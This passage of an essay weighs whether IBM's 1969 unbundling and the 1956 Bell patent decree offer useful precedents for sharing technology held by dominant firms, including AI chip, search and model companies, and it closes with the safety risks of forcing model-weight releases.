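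### IBM charged for what it already gave away

In 1969 IBM started charging for programs it had been giving its customers for free. Bessen misdescribes this change when he writes that the threat of litigation "nudged IBM to open up its platform in 1969". Walmart doesn't give its logistics software to other retailers, so it has no free software to start charging them for. Bessen wants Walmart to do what Amazon did and start supplying something it has kept to itself.

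IBM also had less to lose from a healthy software industry than Walmart would have from a better-equipped competitor. A good payroll program from an outside firm made an IBM mainframe more useful, so when IBM lost software sales, its main business got some benefit. Amazon was in a similar position, because many companies that rent its computers do not compete with its online store. Neither case is much evidence about a firm that must hand its main advantage to a direct rival.

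Even where Amazon's example fits, opening one part of a system may not be enough. Bessen cites research showing that cloud computing helps productive start-ups grow. But Firooz and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Mihet, Rishabh and Gomes in which cheaper computing, like that available after Amazon Web Services launched, favoured large firms with a lot of data and increased concentration. Both findings can be right, because renting computers removes one obstacle for small firms but also makes large firms' data more valuable.

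IBM's 1984 promise to the European Commission to give competitors interface information is closer to Bessen's plan than anything IBM did in 1969, and the promise also came from legal pressure.

That pressure is the strongest support for Bessen's plan in the IBM case, but it depended on the possibility of a breakup, which both IBM and AT&T faced and which Bessen does not want to use as a remedy. He could reasonably reply that a government can threaten a breakup and still prefer sharing. But the threat would have to be believable, and a firm that knows breakups are ruled out has less reason to offer anything.

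IBM's lawyers believed in 1968 that its bundle was illegal, but a retailer does not ordinarily break the law by writing good software and declining to license it. Bessen and colleagues acknowledged in their 2021 summary that the decline in disruption is not a conventional antitrust problem and does not call for the usual antitrust responses. For most of the firms in Bessen's book, spreading their technology would require new legislation or industry rules like those for open banking. The IBM precedent is more relevant to a company that already faces a plausible monopolization case.

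### What happened when Bell had to share

In 1949 the government sued to separate AT&T from Western Electric, which made nearly all the equipment for its telephone companies, and to divide Western Electric into three companies. The Defense Department relied on Bell Labs for military research and lobbied against a breakup. In 1954 AT&T proposed licensing its patents at reasonable royalties instead. The consent decree of January 1956 made AT&T's existing patents free to license for all but three large companies that already had licensing agreements with AT&T. This covered 7,820 patents, or 1.3 percent of all US patents in force. The decree also barred AT&T from businesses outside telecommunications.

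*How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) measured how much other inventors built on these patents. A new patent must cite the earlier ones it builds on, even if they are free to use, so citations give a rough count of follow-on inventions. The economists matched 4,533 Bell patents with about 70,000 others from the same year and technology class that had received the same number of citations before the lawsuit. Without the decree, the two groups should have kept receiving citations at about the same rate.

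They did so until 1954. From 1955, when companies could already see the settlement coming, to 1960, other companies cited each Bell patent about 0.135 times a year, 17 percent more than the expected 0.115. The increase was 32 percent among start-ups and individual inventors, but only about 6 percent among large, old companies. Four companies that already had patent agreements with Bell, including General Electric and RCA, did not cite its patents any more than before, so growing interest in electronics alone is unlikely to explain the increase.

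But the study found no increase in telecommunications equipment, the market the government had sued over and the most likely use for about 42 percent of the patents. AT&T's telephone companies kept buying from Western Electric and refused to connect telephones made by anyone else. So a competitor could use Bell's inventions for free but had almost nobody to sell to. Watzinger and colleagues conclude that licensing is ineffective against this kind of exclusion unless it is combined with a structural remedy, such as a breakup.

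Bessen cites this research in support of compulsory licensing, but it fits poorly with his preference for sharing technology over breaking up firms. Licensing produced gains in industries where Bell did not compete and the decree barred it from entering, but failed where Bell did compete. Retail is different because Walmart does not control where people shop, so a competitor with its software could sell to the same customers. The Bell result is therefore the strongest evidence against Bessen's plan in markets where a dominant firm also controls access to buyers.

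Patents are also easier to share than working systems. A patent is a public document, so the decree mainly removed the need to negotiate and pay for permission. The study found smaller effects among firms that benefited less from the decree, including foreign companies that could use the patents but did not get Bell's technical assistance. A retailer that received Walmart's code would need a lot of help to use it, and might also have to reorganise its business.

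Langlois doubts that the decree changed much. AT&T funded Bell Labs through telephone charges, so it did not depend on royalties. As a huge buyer of electrical equipment, it also gained when its suppliers improved on its inventions. It was already sharing its technology in 1952, when 35 firms paid $25,000 each to attend a Bell symposium on the transistor, the device that replaced vacuum tubes in computers. This is a good reason to doubt Bessen's statement that the decree "created the semiconductor industry". But small firms started citing Bell's patents much more once the royalties were about to end, so the decree did more than formalize what AT&T was already doing. AT&T had also been facing a breakup suit for three years by the time of the symposium, so its openness was not clearly voluntary.

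### Would firms still build what they had to share?

The review in New York Journal of Books asks why a company would spend heavily on a complicated system if it then had to share it with competitors. IPWatchdog's hostile review, *‘Software Ownership is Killing Innovation’*, likens restrictions on software ownership to the government's power to take private property. It proposes making patents more certain so that owners license them for profit. That might help an inventor who wants to sell a licence, but it would not help in the retailer example above, where the owner refuses because no fee the competitor would accept can cover the owner's losses.

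Bessen accepts that sharing can weaken the incentive to invest. He wants governments to choose carefully what firms must share and to experiment, and he says that studies of past compulsory licensing found it helped innovation overall. The Bell decree fits that finding. Bell built on its own patents somewhat less after the decree, but the drop was less than a third of the increase by other companies. AT&T's research spending also stayed at about the same share of its revenue. But Bell had unusual protection because regulators set its rates to give it a return on its investment, a guarantee Walmart doesn't have.

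The wartime evidence has a similar limit. During the First World War, the United States confiscated 4,706 German-owned US patents and licensed 1,246 of them to American firms, according to the Cato Institute's *Does Compulsory Licensing Discourage Invention?*. *Compulsory Licensing* (Moser and Voena, 2012) examined nearly 130,000 chemical inventions and found that the licensing increased American invention by 20 percent. Baten, Bianchi and Moser found that it was also associated with a 28 percent increase in invention in Germany, where the original owners were. These results are evidence against the idea that losing control of a patent makes inventors give up. But German companies could hardly have planned for the confiscation when they did their research, whereas firms would know about a permanent duty to share before they decided what to build.

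Dominant firms might also change what they sell. Langlois notes that after the 1956 decree made IBM license its patents, the company could avoid sharing its technology by using its inventions only in its own machines. A badly designed duty to share technology could therefore encourage the secrecy that Bessen wants to reduce.

Bessen's work with Wang gives him a better reply than the historical studies do. If some of a leader's software spending only takes customers from rivals and discourages those rivals from investing, society loses less when the leader spends a little less. Bessen and Wang have not measured the overall effect, so the size of the difference is unknown. The Bell decree at least limited the damage to incentives, because Bell had to license its existing patents for free but could still charge reasonable royalties on later ones.

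## How far does the IBM precedent apply to AI companies?

The IBM precedent applies best where a dominant company adds an AI assistant to a product people already use, such as a search engine or an office program. It applies poorly to AI models themselves, because several competing companies already sell access to them separately. Many people who cite IBM today argue more broadly that early pressure on large technology companies leaves room for new ones.

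### Who draws the parallel

Lina Khan applied the lessons of IBM to AI in the New York Times in May 2023, when she chaired the Federal Trade Commission. She warned that a handful of companies control the cloud services, computing power and data that AI start-ups need, according to *Lina Khan says that decades-old lessons from IBM could guide the way* (Bove, 2023). She credited IBM's unbundling with "trillions of dollars of growth" and cited the breakup of AT&T in the 1980s.

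Bove presents the unbundling as a response to the rising cost of the trial, although it came six years before the trial opened. He also says the old cases forced companies to disclose how their technology worked, but IBM did not do this in 1969. Khan's use of the precedent has a more basic difficulty, because start-ups can already rent computing power at a stated price. They may find it too expensive, or dislike depending on a supplier that also competes with them, but a separate price would not solve either problem.

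Massarotto (2024) draws a more cautious lesson, about large technology companies in general. She thinks antitrust has served the computer industry best when the company under investigation helped design the remedy, because it knows the market. She prefers such case-by-case agreements to general rules like the European Union's Digital Markets Act. The IBM unbundling is an extreme example, since IBM designed it alone. It also shows the weakness of the approach, because IBM left out operating systems, the software it most wanted to protect.

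Showalter and Edelson apply their account of IBM to Google. They argue that dominant firms invent important technology and then either withhold it or tie it to existing products. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's large language models, in 2017. According to Showalter and Edelson, Google had trained a language model called LaMDA by 2020 but did not release it, partly because managers feared for the company's reputation and partly because the model was hard to fit into the search and advertising business. LaMDA's lead engineers left in frustration. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Google released its own chatbot about four months later.

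This account of a cautious incumbent is believable, but it is weak evidence for antitrust enforcement because a competitor forced the change. The Justice Department had sued Google over search two years before ChatGPT appeared, and the suit had not brought LaMDA to market. Google had also published the transformer, which anyone could use, so it was holding back a product more than a technology. OpenAI built on that published idea, much as Oracle had built its database on an IBM researcher's published idea.

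David Moschella, a fellow at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, takes the opposite view of the IBM case. The foundation receives money from Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft. Moschella argues that new technology, sold by companies such as Intel and Microsoft, ended IBM's leadership, and that the government's suit wasted thirteen years. No court ended IBM's leadership, as he says, but Microsoft's rise depended on licence terms that IBM accepted while it was on trial. He also approves of narrow measures, including IBM's agreement to provide interface specifications, so his position on remedies is closer to Massarotto's than their accounts of the history suggest.

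### What AI companies bundle

| Layer | What comes together | What unbundling would mean | Already separate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Nvidia's AI chips and CUDA, its programming software | A separate price for CUDA | No, CUDA comes free and is made for Nvidia's chips |
| Cloud computing | Google's AI chips and its cloud service | Selling the chips outright | Not as of 2024 |
| Models | A company's model and its own chatbot | Selling other firms access to the model | Yes, through paid interfaces |
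| Search | Search results and AI summaries | Letting users choose another company's summaries | Other companies offer AI search, but on their own sites |
| Office programs | Microsoft's Office and its Copilot assistant | A lower price without Copilot | Depends on the subscription |
| Phones | Google's Play app store and its Gemini assistant | Licensing Play without Gemini | Yes in the United States, under a court order |

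CUDA looks like the closest match to IBM's free software, but pricing it separately would do little to help competing chipmakers. If Nvidia charged $1,000 for CUDA and cut the price of a chip by $1,000, a customer who needs both would pay the same as before, and a rival's chip would be no more attractive. The change would help only companies that sell alternative software for Nvidia's chips.

A rule about interfaces would matter more to rival chipmakers. Massarotto describes one from the FTC's 2009 case against Intel, which ended when Intel agreed to maintain a key interface for at least six years so that it would not limit the performance of competitors' products.

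Google's arrangement for its own chips has a different precedent, the leasing policy that the 1956 decree made IBM change by offering its machines for sale. Showalter and Edelson wrote that Google refused to sell the chips and allowed outsiders to use them only through Google Cloud. That is tying, but much of the industry relies on Nvidia's chips, so Google may well lack the market power that would make the arrangement illegal.

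Unbundling is least necessary for AI models, because developers already sell access to them separately. A software company can pay to use one developer's model in its product and switch to another developer if the price or quality changes. It may still worry that its supplier will launch a competing product, but it does not face IBM's old practice of including software in the price of hardware that customers had to pay for anyway.

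The IBM remedy is hardest to copy in consumer search. Unbundling helped software firms because IBM began charging separately for software it had supplied at no extra charge. Google charges its users nothing for search or for the AI summaries it began adding in 2024, so there is no combined price to split. Ordering it to charge for summaries would make consumers pay for something they now get free. Regulators have therefore concentrated on which assistant a phone or browser offers first.

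Auer and Manne (2024), in *On the Origin of Platforms*, object that the open designs officials favour have already failed in the market, and that users may value closed, integrated products. This objection deserves some weight, and many of IBM's customers also disliked unbundling. But people also keep what comes with a device because they never look for alternatives, so the popularity of a built-in assistant does not prove that they prefer it.

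### The search case against Google

The Google search case is the most developed test of these ideas. The government sued Google in October 2020, and in August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that the company had illegally maintained its monopoly. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026), Google handled nearly 90 percent of US searches by 2020. In 2021 it paid browser companies, phone makers and wireless carriers $26.3 billion under contracts that made it the exclusive default search engine. The extra searches gave Google more data to improve its results and deprived competitors of that data. Google also tied products together by requiring phone makers that wanted the Play store to install its search tool and its Chrome browser.

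AI chatbots hardly figured in the 2023 trial but were central to the 2025 remedies hearing, and Mehta wrote that their emergence had "changed the course of this case". The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025) therefore also covers Google's AI products. Google may not require phone makers to install Gemini as a condition of licensing Play or any other Google app, and its contracts for default placement may last no more than a year. Google can still ship search and Gemini in one software package, as long as phone makers can switch off whatever they decline to license. The ban on exclusive contracts runs for six years, according to MediaPost's *Judge Won't Immediately Pause Google Antitrust Order*.

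Unlike IBM's unbundling, the judgment also requires Google to share data and search results with competitors. Competitors that meet security standards and plan to compete in search, including AI companies, can obtain data about the pages in Google's search index at marginal cost. Google must also give them some of the user data used in its ranking systems. They can license Google's search results for five years, at first for up to 40 percent of their US queries. That limit then declines so that they have a reason to build their own search engines. Google does not have to disclose its algorithms or its finished language models.

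The government has appealed Mehta's refusal to ban Google's payments for default placement, but not his refusal to make Google sell Chrome. Mehta feared that a ban on payments would hurt the companies that receive them, and he thought AI companies were better able to compete for these deals than existing search engines had been. The U.S. Department of Justice replies that he first had to decide whether competition could recover without a ban, since Google can use its monopoly profits to outbid newcomers. The Bell decree gives that argument some support. Free patents did not help telephone equipment makers who had almost nobody to sell to. Similarly, better search data may do little for an AI company that can't afford to reach users.

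Google is appealing the whole ruling and maintains that it won "fair and square", MediaPost's *Google Petitions Appeals Court To Scrap Search Monopoly Verdict* reports. It also objects to sharing data with AI companies, because their products were outside the markets in which the court found a monopoly. The government answers that Google itself proposed applying the contract restrictions to AI, and that the remedy in the Microsoft case of the early 2000s also covered newer technologies that had played no part in the finding against Microsoft.

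Google asked Mehta to suspend the data sharing during the appeal. But according to PYMNTS, Google did not ask him to suspend the limits on preloading apps such as Gemini, and was "prepared to do everything short of turning over its data" or supplying search results and ads. IBM made a similar choice in 1969 with its operating system. Both companies were more willing to give up a bundle than the asset that best protected their position.

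Mehta denied the request in May 2026 because the sharing was still months away, according to MLex's *Google denied move to stay judgment in US DOJ search monopoly suit* (2026). Google has since complained that the enforcers' proposals for carrying out the order go beyond what Mehta intended, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*. Both sides asked the appeals court to hear the case as early as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

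In September 2026 another judge, Leonie Brinkema, declined to break up Google's advertising technology business, although she had found that Google held illegal monopolies. Vaheesan (2026), in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, argues that both judges left Google able to keep competing unfairly. His employer, the Open Markets Institute, filed briefs supporting the government. Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'* reports that US enforcers have failed in all three recent attempts to break up major technology companies, with trials of Amazon and Apple still to come. These failures weaken the kind of threat that helped make IBM act early.

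### Microsoft and the European cases

Microsoft's position is closer to IBM's in 1967 and 1968, when the government was investigating but had not sued. Bloomberg reported in November 2024 that the FTC had opened a broad inquiry into Microsoft. In early 2026, it reported that the agency was asking competitors about topics including the bundling of AI with Windows and Office. Microsoft first sold Copilot to businesses as a $30-a-month add-on, but in January 2025 it included the assistant in its consumer Office subscriptions and raised their price.

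Microsoft has already unbundled another product under antitrust pressure. In 2023, after the European Commission opened an investigation, Microsoft began selling Office in Europe without Teams, its workplace chat and video program, at a lower price. The Commission considered this insufficient, and in September 2025 it accepted a settlement that included a 50 percent larger price difference on some versions. The discount for leaving out Teams is in effect the price of Teams, so a larger discount makes it easier for competitors to compete on price, as a higher price for IBM's programs did. Requiring Microsoft to offer a similar discount for leaving out Copilot would work the same way.

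Unbundling like IBM's would not work for a chatbot that cannot reach customers at all. In October 2025 Meta announced terms that would keep other companies' general-purpose chatbots off WhatsApp, where it offers its own assistant. In December the European Commission opened an investigation, and Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend the terms until the Italian investigation was complete. The Italian order came about two months after Meta's announcement, which shows that an authority can act quickly when it does not wait for a final decision.

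### More competitors and less time

No company leads in AI models the way IBM led in computers in 1967, when it had 70 percent of the market. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all sell models close to the best available. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are only months behind, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026).

Before 1969, IBM's free programs limited what smaller firms could charge, whereas free open-weight models from challengers now limit what the leading AI companies can charge, because customers will pay extra only for better quality or convenience. The case for intervention is stronger in search, where Google's share is larger than IBM's was, and possibly in chips.

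The pace of AI is a more serious problem for antitrust. Reason Foundation's *Google avoids court-ordered breakup as AI revitalizes competition* argues that AI disrupted Google's search business while the court was still deciding on a remedy. Mehta partly agreed, finding that chatbots were a potential threat to Google but had not removed the need for search engines. Because he held a separate hearing on remedies, he could include products in the remedy that barely existed when the case began. But the data sharing it required had still not started five and a half years after the government sued.

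IBM introduced separate prices about two and a half years after the government began investigating it, and only about six months after deciding to change. It moved that fast because it acted before any court had ruled. An AI company under investigation could do the same, or it could wait and hope that the market changes before the case ends.

### Selling access and releasing a model

Forcing AI companies to share their technology could also spread dangerous abilities, a risk that IBM's database programs did not pose. In April 2026 Anthropic limited its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. The aim was to let them use it to secure their software. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), a review by the research group Epoch AI, found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of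 the trend. The practical gain in finding flaws was less clear.

If a competition authority had made Anthropic publish the model's weights that April, anyone with enough computing power could have run it. Users could have trained away its safeguards, and Anthropic could not have watched for misuse or taken the copies back. Open-weight models follow the leading models closely, so keeping the weights private may only delay open access to similar capabilities by some months, but that time is useful to people repairing software.

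When a company sells access to a model separately, the model stays on the company's own computers, so the company can still refuse a request, close an account or withdraw the service. In June 2026 Anthropic put Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, on general sale with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. It could not have enforced those safeguards on someone running a downloaded copy.

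Paid access still carries risk, because criminals can be customers and some will find ways around the safeguards. The danger would grow if an unbundling order also made a company serve every buyer on equal terms, so such an order would need an exception for dangerous uses. Companies would then be tempted to stretch the exception to keep out competitors. IBM's product divisions did something similar when they insisted that operating systems were too essential to price separately. The Google judgment guards against this by having the government, advised by a technical committee, set the privacy and security rules for sharing user data.
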